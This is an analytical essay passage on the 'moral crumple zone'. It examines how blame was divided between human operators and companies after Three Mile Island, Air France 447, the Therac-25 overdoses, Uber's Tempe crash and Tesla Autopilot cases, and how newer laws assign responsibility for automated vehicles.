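Perrow's reading of the accident partly conflicts with Elish's. If the accident was inevitable, as Perrow's theory implies, it seems as pointless to blame the managers as the operators. But Elish's details suggest that more people deserved blame, because the managers ignored a troublesome filter for weeks. This was ordinary neglect that they could have avoided. Perrow could still be right about nuclear plants in general, since a plant with clean filters might eventually have failed through some other combination of faults.

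### The headlines and the Kemeny report

Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story in May was headlined "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident". Elish points out that this story mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end, but its opening sentence said the operators had made the accident worse "because they could not tell what was happening in the reactor", which is most of the operators' defence. Time's *Human error is to blame* supports her argument better. It summarises an official report which found that the operators had refused to believe instruments showing that the core was getting dangerously hot.

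According to Elish, the newspapers relied on press releases from the plant's management, the state governor's office and the NRC. The management and the NRC had at first hidden the extent of the damage. Much of the information about the plant therefore came from the organisations with the most to lose from doubts about it. A moral crumple zone could plausibly form this way without any reporter being biased against operators.

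President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Elish quotes the commission's statement that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. She reads this as emphasising human failure in contrast to working technology, although she acknowledges that the commission also described systemic problems.

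The surrounding text makes her reading harder to defend. Just before this passage, the Kemeny Commission explained that by "people-related" problems it meant the organisations that built, ran and regulated nuclear plants as well as the "shortcomings of individual human beings". The sentence after the quotation lists problems with the operators, the plant's management and the NRC. The "human failures" were therefore partly failures by managers and regulators, whom Elish also wanted people to notice.

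In its formal findings, published in the *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the Kemeny Commission concluded that equipment failures started the accident and made it harder for staff to recognise the plant's condition. But the commission also found that the operators were inadequately trained and made improper decisions that turned a minor incident into a serious one. Physics Today reported this fairly at the time, saying that the operators were not entirely to blame, but its readers were physicists, and far more people would have seen the Los Angeles Times.

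The commission concluded that regulators and engineers had focused too much on equipment. They had studied sudden, large failures, such as a break in a huge pipe, which automatic systems have to handle because people react too slowly. They had paid less attention to small failures that develop gradually and have to be handled by an operator who understands the plant. One NRC official testified that his colleagues had regarded the operator as "a force for good", so leaving the operator out of the analysis seemed cautious. They had not considered that an operator might misread the instruments and make things worse.

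Elish also quotes Mike Gray, a journalist who said in a 1999 documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone. She takes this as a sign that people still blamed the operators twenty years later. But Gray also criticized the design, much as the commission had, saying that the designers had thought of everything except what would happen if the operators intervened.

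### Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, in which the pilot's stick sends signals to computers that move the control surfaces. In the usual mode, which Airbus calls normal law, the computers block commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits, so a pilot can't stall it even by pulling the stick all the way back. If the computers lose data they need, they switch to alternate law, which lacks this protection. Elish attributes the protection to the autopilot, but the flight-control computers provide it even when a pilot is flying by hand.

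A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, because the air stops following its upper surface and the wing loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. In Elish's account, the angle should have been about 3 degrees at this point in the flight, and the wing would stall at about 10.

The captain had left the cockpit for a rest when the speed readings became unreliable at 2:10:05 UTC. BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, concluded in its *Final Report* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the computers changed to alternate law. One of the two copilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. Neither copilot could feel what the other was doing, because the two sticks are not linked, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled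 back. The captain returned after about a minute and a half. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the speed readings became unreliable.

The stall warning made things worse. As the angle rose past 40 degrees and the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, until raising the nose silenced it. This helps to explain why the crew did not recover later in the fall, but not how they got into the stall. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the warning had already sounded, correctly and continuously, for 54 seconds.

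BEA described the accident as a succession of six events. The first is the icing and the disconnection of the autopilot, and the other five are things the crew did wrong or failed to do. BEA wrote that its investigations are not intended to apportion blame, though anyone who read only this list would probably blame the pilots. It also addressed 41 recommendations to aviation authorities on matters such as certification, pilot training, simulators and cockpit ergonomics. Investigators can describe a pilot's mistakes in detail and still conclude that the remedy is to improve the training and the equipment, which is roughly what Lederer had asked for in 1974.

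Elish's example of the American coverage is a CNN story headlined "Final Air France crash report says pilots failed to react swiftly". Readers learned only in the second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and was beginning to replace the probes, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. She contrasts this with a 1986 newspaper article about the A320, Airbus's first airliner of this type, in which an expert said it would be smart enough to protect everyone aboard from "any dumb moves by the pilot". The A330 that crashed had lost that protection when it lost its speed readings.

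Other coverage was more balanced. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) had a neutral headline and quoted the finding about ice before the one about control inputs. Flying's *The Final Chapter* described a complicated series of events, almost all of them connected with "crew training and expectations". Training is the airline's job, so this account spreads responsibility further than CNN's headline did. But both are specialist publications, and Elish's argument is about what the general public read.

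### The argument about certification

Elish attributes the focus on pilots to certification, which leaves no other part of the system to call faulty. Regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of equipment. By their standard, it works correctly if it disconnects when it can't continue and gives the pilot the specified time to take over. On Flight 447 the autopilot did disconnect when it lost reliable speed readings, so it had not malfunctioned. In her view the main causes lay in the interaction between the crew and the automation, which no certificate covers. An investigator looking for the part that failed to meet its standard will therefore blame the pilot.

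This is the most original part of the article, because it describes how blame could shift without anyone intending it. It also connects to the handoff problem, since the standard treats the machine's duties as over once it disconnects, even though the crew still has the hardest part to do.

The evidence for this argument is weaker. Elish's source is the FAA's 2011 guidance for small aircraft, and an A330 is a large airliner that regulators certify under different rules. The guidance illustrates a way of thinking but doesn't establish what the A330's certificates covered. The probes, which were certified, also failed when they iced up. BEA found that the autopilot had behaved as designed, but it looked beyond the pilots to the stall warning and the cockpit displays, and it made recommendations about both ergonomics and certification. The argument may be a better description of how a regulator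 or a manufacturer's lawyer thinks than of how accident investigators think.

Elish still accepts, as she and Hwang did in 2015, that automation has made flying safer. Suppose a new system prevents ten crashes a year and causes one by handing control to crews who can't cope. An airline should install it, because there would be nine fewer crashes a year. That benefit doesn't make the crew in the remaining crash any more to blame. They have run into a known weakness of a system worth having, and the people who accepted that weakness on everyone's behalf are better placed to answer for it.

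### The trials of Airbus and Air France

The French courts have spent far longer than the newspapers did examining who was responsible for the crash of Flight 447. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019. A higher chamber sent Airbus and Air France to trial in 2021, and in April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both of involuntary manslaughter.

According to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), the judge listed four negligent acts by Airbus and one by Air France. The acquittal therefore did not put the blame back on the pilots. Airbus had failed to get the vulnerable type of probe replaced or to combine different airlines' reports to see the pattern. The cockpit display gave the pilots less detail about the faults than the aircraft sent to engineers on the ground. At Three Mile Island, too, the operators lacked information that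 the automatic system had. The judge acquitted the companies because he or she held that a "probable" link between the negligence and the crash was not enough for a criminal conviction. Both companies remained liable for the damage under civil law.

Prosecutors had told the court that the evidence was too weak, but they appealed ten days after the acquittal. On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

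The court's summary of its findings, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists four faults by Airbus:

- It did not program the cockpit display to show a message explaining the source of the failure in the first seconds.
- It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident. Experts told the court that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
- It underestimated how serious the loss of speed readings was, and kept it in the category "major" instead of "hazardous".
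- It was slow to pass on what it knew about the icing to the airlines.

Air France's two faults were inadequate training and a failure to learn from its crews, who had reported repeated icing incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court found that each fault had certainly, though indirectly, contributed to the deaths. It rejected the defence that the pilots' faults alone had caused the crash.

Airbus's fault in classifying the failure as "major" supports Elish's certification argument better than her own source does. European certification guidance separates "major" failures from "hazardous" ones partly by the crew's ability to cope. A major failure gives the crew more work, whereas in a hazardous one regulators assume that the crew may not be able to do its work accurately or completely. By leaving the failure in the lower category, Airbus in effect relied on the pilots to manage it. The court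 found that the higher category would have allowed the regulator to order training changes and ground the aircraft.

The two courts disagreed mainly about causation, since both found negligence and criticised the display. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the presiding judge on appeal said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". On this view, a pilot's mistake does not break the chain between a company's negligence and a crash if the negligence made the mistake likely. The American judge in *Goldsmith* had reasoned the other way about the unguarded compass button.

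The word "certain" is still open to doubt. The crews who reported icing in 2008 and 2009 evidently landed safely, so the failure did not make a crash inevitable, and nobody can know whether this crew would have lowered the nose if the display had shown a clearer message. But the stronger point against both companies is that those incidents had warned them. The crew of Flight 447 had four minutes to deal with a problem that the companies had known about for months.

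AFP also quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. Taken literally, this would clear the pilots completely, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the companies contributed indirectly. The pilots were dead and not on trial, so the court did not have to decide how much blame they deserved. The French pilots' union SNPL concluded more cautiously, in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), that the accident was more than an isolated human error. The head of the victims' association said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the pilots, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

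Airbus announced an appeal the same day, in a statement titled *AF447 Flight* (2026), to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Air France said it would appeal too. The court reviews questions of law and could send the case back for a third trial, so the convictions are not final.

The legal outcome so far runs against what Elish feared. The coverage she cites focused first on the pilots, but the courts still held the two companies responsible. That took seventeen years, and the fines equal a few minutes of either company's revenue. The ruling was also French, while Elish's claim about perceptions concerned the United States. Analysts told Reuters, in a report carried by Insurance Journal, that the verdict was unlikely to change regulators' views of the crash.

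### The Therac-25 and Nissenbaum's barriers

Elish does not think every automated system has a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. If a technician entered and corrected commands quickly, a software fault could make the machine deliver an overdose while the screen indicated little or no dose, so the technician might repeat the treatment. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and a June 1986 New York Times headline attributed a death to a "Computer Mistake".

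Elish compares the three cases to identify when she would expect operators to be blamed. The accident would be highly publicised, and the blame would be likely to form in the immediate aftermath, before anyone has investigated. The operators would have been able to tell that something was wrong, so people can ask why they did not fix it. The system would have worked as designed, leaving no obvious defect to blame.

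| | Three Mile Island | Air France 447 | Therac-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Immediate | Immediate | Delayed |
| What the operators could tell | That something was wrong, but not what | Enough to recognise a stall, amid confusing signals | Almost nothing until patients reported pain |
| The automatic system | Shut the reactor down as designed, but a valve jammed | Disconnected as designed after the probes iced up | Had a software fault |
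| Emphasis in the coverage Elish cites | Operators | Pilots | Computer |

The condition about timing fits her own cases badly. For two years after the crash of Flight 447, the only evidence of its cause was a set of coded maintenance messages about the aircraft's systems. The pilots' actions became prominent only after searchers found the wreckage and flight recorders in 2011, and the CNN story appeared in July 2012. The pilots were therefore blamed because of what an investigation found. Elish also says that the Therac-25 accidents took nearly two years to become public, but the delay was closer to one year, since the first known overdose was in June 1985.

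The condition about design has a similar weakness. A relief valve that jams open is not working as intended, and neither is a speed sensor blocked by ice. The distinction holds only if the "system" means the automatic controls and excludes the parts they depend on.

A simpler reason the Therac-25 technicians escaped blame is that they could prove the machine was faulty. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, where two of the overdoses happened, the technician and the hospital's physicist worked out which keystrokes set off the fault and could reproduce it at will. The pilots of Flight 447 could not offer similar proof, because they had died and their aircraft was at the bottom of the Atlantic.

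The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had used the same accidents to make a different point in a 1996 essay, which described four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. First, when many people contribute to a product, no single person seems responsible for what it does. Second, developers treat bugs as unavoidable. Third, people blame the computer, as if it were a moral agent. Fourth, companies own software without accepting liability for the harm it causes. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies these barriers to machine learning.

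Elish says her concept describes who fills these gaps in accountability, not why they arise. Blaming the computer is nearly the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because it shifts blame from humans to the machine. For example, the "Computer Mistake" headline was fair to the technician, but it left out the programmers and executives behind the machine, whom Nissenbaum wanted to hold accountable. Blaming either the pilot or the computer can mean that nobody asks about the company.

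Elish's evidence can't show whether operators usually get the blame. She cites two headlines and a documentary for Three Mile Island, one news story for Flight 447 and one headline for the Therac-25. She chose the first two cases because she thought they showed the pattern. The three cases also differ in publicity, in what the operators knew and in what went wrong, and three are too few to tell which difference mattered. A proper test would use a list of accidents compiled without regard to who got the blame, and all the coverage of them in a fixed set of newspapers. Readers who did not know the hypothesis would record who was blamed in each story, then do the same for coverage after the official report came out, to see whether the blame had moved.

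## Who was held responsible for automated-driving crashes, 2018 to 2026

In 2019 Elish asked whether self-driving cars would create moral crumple zones, and answered, "Probably." A test case had begun the year before, on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to watch the road from behind the wheel and take over if the software failed. Vasquez pleaded guilty to a crime five years after the crash, while Uber never faced a criminal charge.

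### What the Uber software detected

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's sensors and driving software. It was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

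| Time before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
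| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors worked throughout. The software failed because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it repeatedly lost the record of Herzberg's steady walk across the road. It also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to expect them, using motorised dummies on a closed course.

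Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. When the software recognised an emergency and avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g, or a very sudden increase in braking, it therefore waited one second to check the hazard and give the operator a chance to act. It did not alert the operator that this second had begun. Afterwards it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

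The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 m. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg, but far more slowly. The software prevented such hard braking by limiting deceleration to 7 m/s² and letting it rise by only 5 m/s² each second. Reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact.

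The Volvo also came with a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber's installation switched it off whenever the self-driving software was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but in a British research centre's track test with a dummy, the car also either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

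After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands took priority. The technical obstacles were real, but Uber could evidently have solved them before testing on public roads.

### What the safety driver did

A camera facing into the car recorded where Vasquez was looking. In the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone before setting off. She looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The final glance began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. According to a streaming company's records, her account was playing a television programme from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, and the crash happened at 9:58.

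Her explanations changed. She told NTSB investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled the test system, but the tablet had recorded no activity at the time. She also said her own phone was in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she had been reading a work messaging program on the company phone, which was on her knee, while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, her employer's software was distracting her. No trial tested this account, and the phone was out of the camera's view.

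The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 74 m away, with Herzberg in plain view. The investigators calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped in time. This limit seems cautious, because the car needed only about 22 m to stop and could have travelled for another 52 m, or about 2.6 seconds, before braking. Drivers commonly take around 1.5 seconds to brake for an unexpected hazard.

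Visual Expert, a website on human perception in accidents, argues that people who supervise a self-driving car perform much worse than people who drive an ordinary one. It says the NTSB accepted this in its analysis, then contradicted it by naming Vasquez's inattention as the cause. Vasquez's eyes were off the road for five of the last six seconds before the crash, so her reaction time had little to do with it. The objection would be stronger if she had been watching the road and had reacted too slowly.

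It is more convincing as an explanation of why she looked away. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. That night, the car had handed control back to her only once, for a few seconds, more than 19 minutes before the crash.

But the programme started playing a few minutes before the car reached a public road. Vasquez seems to have decided in advance that she would not need to watch all the time, rather than losing attention after half an hour of watching, as Bainbridge's research would predict. The prosecutor told the court that she "had one job and one job only". Months of uneventful trips may have encouraged her decision, but she still made it, against her employer's rules.

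This is the best argument against treating Vasquez as a moral crumple zone. Nobody can watch an empty road perfectly for a whole shift, so it would be unfair to blame a safety driver for an occasional lapse, but not watching television is a much easier duty. She had accepted that duty, was trained to carry it out, and had a working brake pedal. She mainly had to look through the windscreen, which is easier than making sense of confusing instruments in the dark, as the pilots of Flight 447 had to do.

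### What Uber knew about its operators

Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did, but it cut the crew to one person in the autumn of 2017. The company told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change let it run more cars. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that managers were pressing operators to "crush miles" at the time and that the staff who trained them were uneasy about the change. Uber denies that cost was a factor.

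The second person had also kept the first one attentive. On his first day alone, an operator in Pittsburgh took a photograph with his phone and reported himself. Managers then showed him video of himself still typing after the car had moved off, which he did not remember doing. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, fired nine and retrained nine. Others probably went uncaught, because supervisors seldom checked the videos unless someone had reported a colleague.

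Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed a video of Vasquez. After the crash, the company installed a system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. More than 23 minutes before the crash, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. With such a system, the trip could have been ended long before the car hit Herzberg.

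Other companies had already learned that people make poor monitors. In 2013 Google let employees commute in its self-driving cars and told them to watch the road. Some typed on their phones or fell asleep, and Google ended the trial within weeks. Five days before the Tempe crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives and lawyers to complain that operators were poorly trained and to urge them to put a second operator back in each car.

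The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of automated-vehicle testing. Toxicology tests had found a high level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood. Ranking the operator first and the company second is easy to read as assigning blame, although the NTSB, like the French investigators of Flight 447, says it does not do so.

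In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, applied the word "complacency" more even-handedly, both to Vasquez, who stopped watching because the car was performing well, and to Uber, which removed the second person for much the same reason. Uber's complacency seems less excusable, because the company had records of its operators' behaviour and time to think about them.

### From the police chief's statement to the plea

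Within days of the crash, before investigators had examined the software, Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that Uber "would likely not be at fault", but did not rule out charges against the backup driver. According to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019), Elish said that the headlines also moved from Uber to the driver within days. Her account predicts that blame will settle this early.

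The video that police released early on was also misleading. In it, Herzberg seems to emerge from darkness about two seconds before the impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see much further than is visible in the video. The police later concluded that the crash had been "entirely avoidable", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019). The investigation therefore strengthened the case against Vasquez, but it also revealed faults at Uber that the police chief could not have known about.

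Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. Polk recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" and returned the case to Maricopa County.

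Polk wrote in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, so prosecutors cleared Uber without the board's findings, the fullest account of the company's conduct. Those findings might not have changed the decision, since poor safety management is not automatically a crime.

Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Safety advocates objected that the charge left out her employer, Uber, and others who had made the crash more likely, according to Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that after Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completes it, the court can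 reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour.

Uber faced some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. The settlement also avoided a court ruling on who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone (Fortune, 2018). Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing, and the company closed its programme there (Fortune, 2019). It stopped testing everywhere for nine months and sold its self-driving division in 2020.

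The Tempe crash fits Elish's definition only in part. The law did concentrate criminal blame on Vasquez, the nearest human, although Uber's choices had made her failure more likely and more dangerous. But she had more control than the definition suggests, and she deserved a good deal of the blame. The technology did not keep its good reputation either, since the crash badly damaged Uber's programme and slowed the rest of the industry. The unfairness lies mainly in how the law treated Uber, and clearing Vasquez would not have corrected it.

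### Tesla drivers in the criminal courts

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but it requires the driver to supervise. Its drivers are customers rather than paid monitors, and they get nothing like Vasquez's three weeks of training. Elish noted that in 2015 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel but insisted that they remained responsible.

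On 29 December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph (119 km/h) and hit a Honda Civic. Both people in the Civic, Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, died. Prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. NHPR describes the case as probably the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system. He pleaded no contest, which means accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

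The prosecution held only the driver criminally responsible. Autopilot could not respond to traffic lights at the time, so it had not malfunctioned in the narrow sense used in certification, which Elish criticises. Even so, a driver leaving a freeway at that speed should have noticed the problem, and this driver had longer to brake than Vasquez did. Tesla's reason for letting the system stay on in conditions it could not handle remains unexplained, and a manslaughter case against the driver gives nobody much reason to explain it.

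### *Benavides v. Tesla* and the division of fault

Civil courts can divide fault between several parties, which criminal courts don't normally do. At first, California juries found for Tesla, in two Autopilot cases in 2023, one of them over a crash that killed the driver. In 2024, just before trial, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose car had hit a highway barrier in 2018 while a game was active on his phone. Because of the settlement, no jury decided how much his inattention and Autopilot's steering had each contributed to the crash.

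*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash near Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 mph (97 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and seriously injured him. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash.

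The plaintiffs did not deny that McGee was at fault, and he had already settled with them. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways but let drivers use it on other roads, had not done enough to keep drivers attentive, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. An expert also recovered data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find. Plaintiffs in the older autopilot cases usually lacked such evidence.

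On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

Tesla argued that a pretrial agreement capped punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. If the cap were based on Tesla's $43 million share of compensatory damages, the total would fall to about $172 million. If it were based on the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million and the total would not change. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

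The case is the clearest example so far of shared blame. The jurors evidently thought that even when a driver is mostly at fault, a company that made the mistake more likely is also responsible. The Paris appeal court later reasoned similarly about Flight 447. If the Arizona prosecutors had been able to divide responsibility this way, their result might have matched the NTSB's findings more closely.

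This was only one verdict, however, and other juries had sided with Tesla. The victims in that case were bystanders who had done nothing wrong and had never agreed to any warning, so a driver who sued over their own injuries might get less sympathy. Tesla settled more Autopilot cases in the following months, including one over the death of 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado. The settlements may mean that the company had come to fear juries, but they set no precedent.

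### Britain's user-in-charge immunity

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to assign much of the fault for a crash in advance, instead of leaving a jury to divide it afterwards. The government first has to authorise a vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, then becomes responsible for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and, while the system is driving, cannot be guilty of an offence arising from how it drives.

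Under the Act, the user-in-charge does not have to monitor the driving, but still has to insure the car, keep it roadworthy and make sure that children wear seat belts. They must also be fit to drive, because the car can issue a "transition demand", a request to take over within a set time. The immunity lasts through that time and normally ends when it runs out.

How fair this is will depend on how long the handoff lasts. An international regulation on automated lane-keeping already requires at least ten seconds' warning before the car begins to stop by itself, longer than the three seconds that American guidance assumed for pilots. Ten seconds is enough to put down a book and find the brake, but it may not be enough to understand a complicated junction, so the car also has to be able to stop safely if nobody responds.

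The Act makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from the regulator or provide false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or suffers serious injury. Managers can be personally liable. These offences address a problem that Elish and Hwang identified in 2015, which is that manufacturers know far more about their systems than users do.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme needs further regulations. The government aims to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, so the immunity does not yet protect anyone on British roads. It also would not have helped someone in Vasquez's position, because it covers authorised vehicles, and a car under test has a safety driver because nobody has yet shown that it can drive itself.

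### Citing a car with no driver

Police who stop a driverless taxi may have nobody to ticket. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a taxi run by Waymo, Google's sister company, after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They could only report the turn to the company, because state law let them ticket a human driver, but not a car, for a moving violation.

Since 1 July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 has allowed police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Unlike an ordinary traffic ticket, the notice carries no automatic fine, but the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit. That could matter far more to a taxi company than a fine of a few hundred dollars, but only if the department is willing to act on repeated minor offences.

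Under a 2017 Texas law, the owner of an automated driving system counts as its operator for the purposes of traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the vehicle. The United States has no national rule of this kind, so the same manoeuvre by the same car can have different legal consequences in neighbouring states.

Before the notices existed, California could already penalize companies by suspending their permits. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her still underneath, dragging her about 6 m. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, accusing the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to federal investigators,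 and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

Cruise, the maker, took much of the blame, even though a human driver had caused the first collision and fled. Much of the harm to the company came from its own conduct after the crash, though another obvious explanation is that the taxi had no safety driver to blame. The criminal fine was for Cruise's report, not for its software, so the case does not establish that prosecutors would charge a company simply because its car injured someone.

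### Remote staff

Driverless taxis still depend on people. When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks through its cameras and suggests an answer or a route. Waymo told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that these workers, some of them in the Philippines, advise the cars but do not drive them. Other companies have also had people steer vehicles remotely over a data link.

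A remote driver is an operator in much the same sense as Vasquez, but has a narrower view and a delayed signal. A remote adviser has even less control, answering questions when the software sends them, and the software then determines how to carry out the answer. Because the adviser was not watching the car a moment earlier, they face a handoff problem with even less context than a safety driver has.

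An incident in San Francisco in January 2024 illustrates the risk. A Waymo car entered a junction on a red light, and a moped rider who braked to avoid it fell. Waymo attributed the error to a remote worker who had given the car an incorrect instruction. That may be the immediate cause, but it doesn't explain why the car requested human help at a junction with a working traffic light, or why its software followed an instruction to drive through a red light.

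Rules such as those in Texas and California hold the company responsible for the car's traffic violations, no matter which employee advised the car. They do not prevent the company from firing that employee, or a prosecutor from charging someone whose instruction contributes to a death. A remote worker in another country may be harder to prosecute than a safety driver at the scene. But the remote worker is also less able to contest the company's version of events, because the company holds the video, the messages and the software's records.

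## Experiments on how people divide blame between humans and machines

Experiments can show whether people blame operators too much, because the operator and the machine can be made to do the same thing. That never quite happens in real accidents, so verdicts and headlines can't show this. Researchers write a short description of an accident, called a vignette, vary one detail between groups of readers, and ask each reader how much blame the people and machines in it deserve.

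Participants in vignette experiments judge blame under different conditions from jurors. They usually read a paragraph or two online, and hear no witnesses, lawyers or instructions from a judge. They also tend to rate each party on a separate scale, so they can blame everyone heavily, whereas the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to divide 100% of the fault. A high rating for the operator can be judged excessive only against a standard for how much blame the operator deserved, such as equal blame for equal mistakes, and many studies don't set one.

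### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

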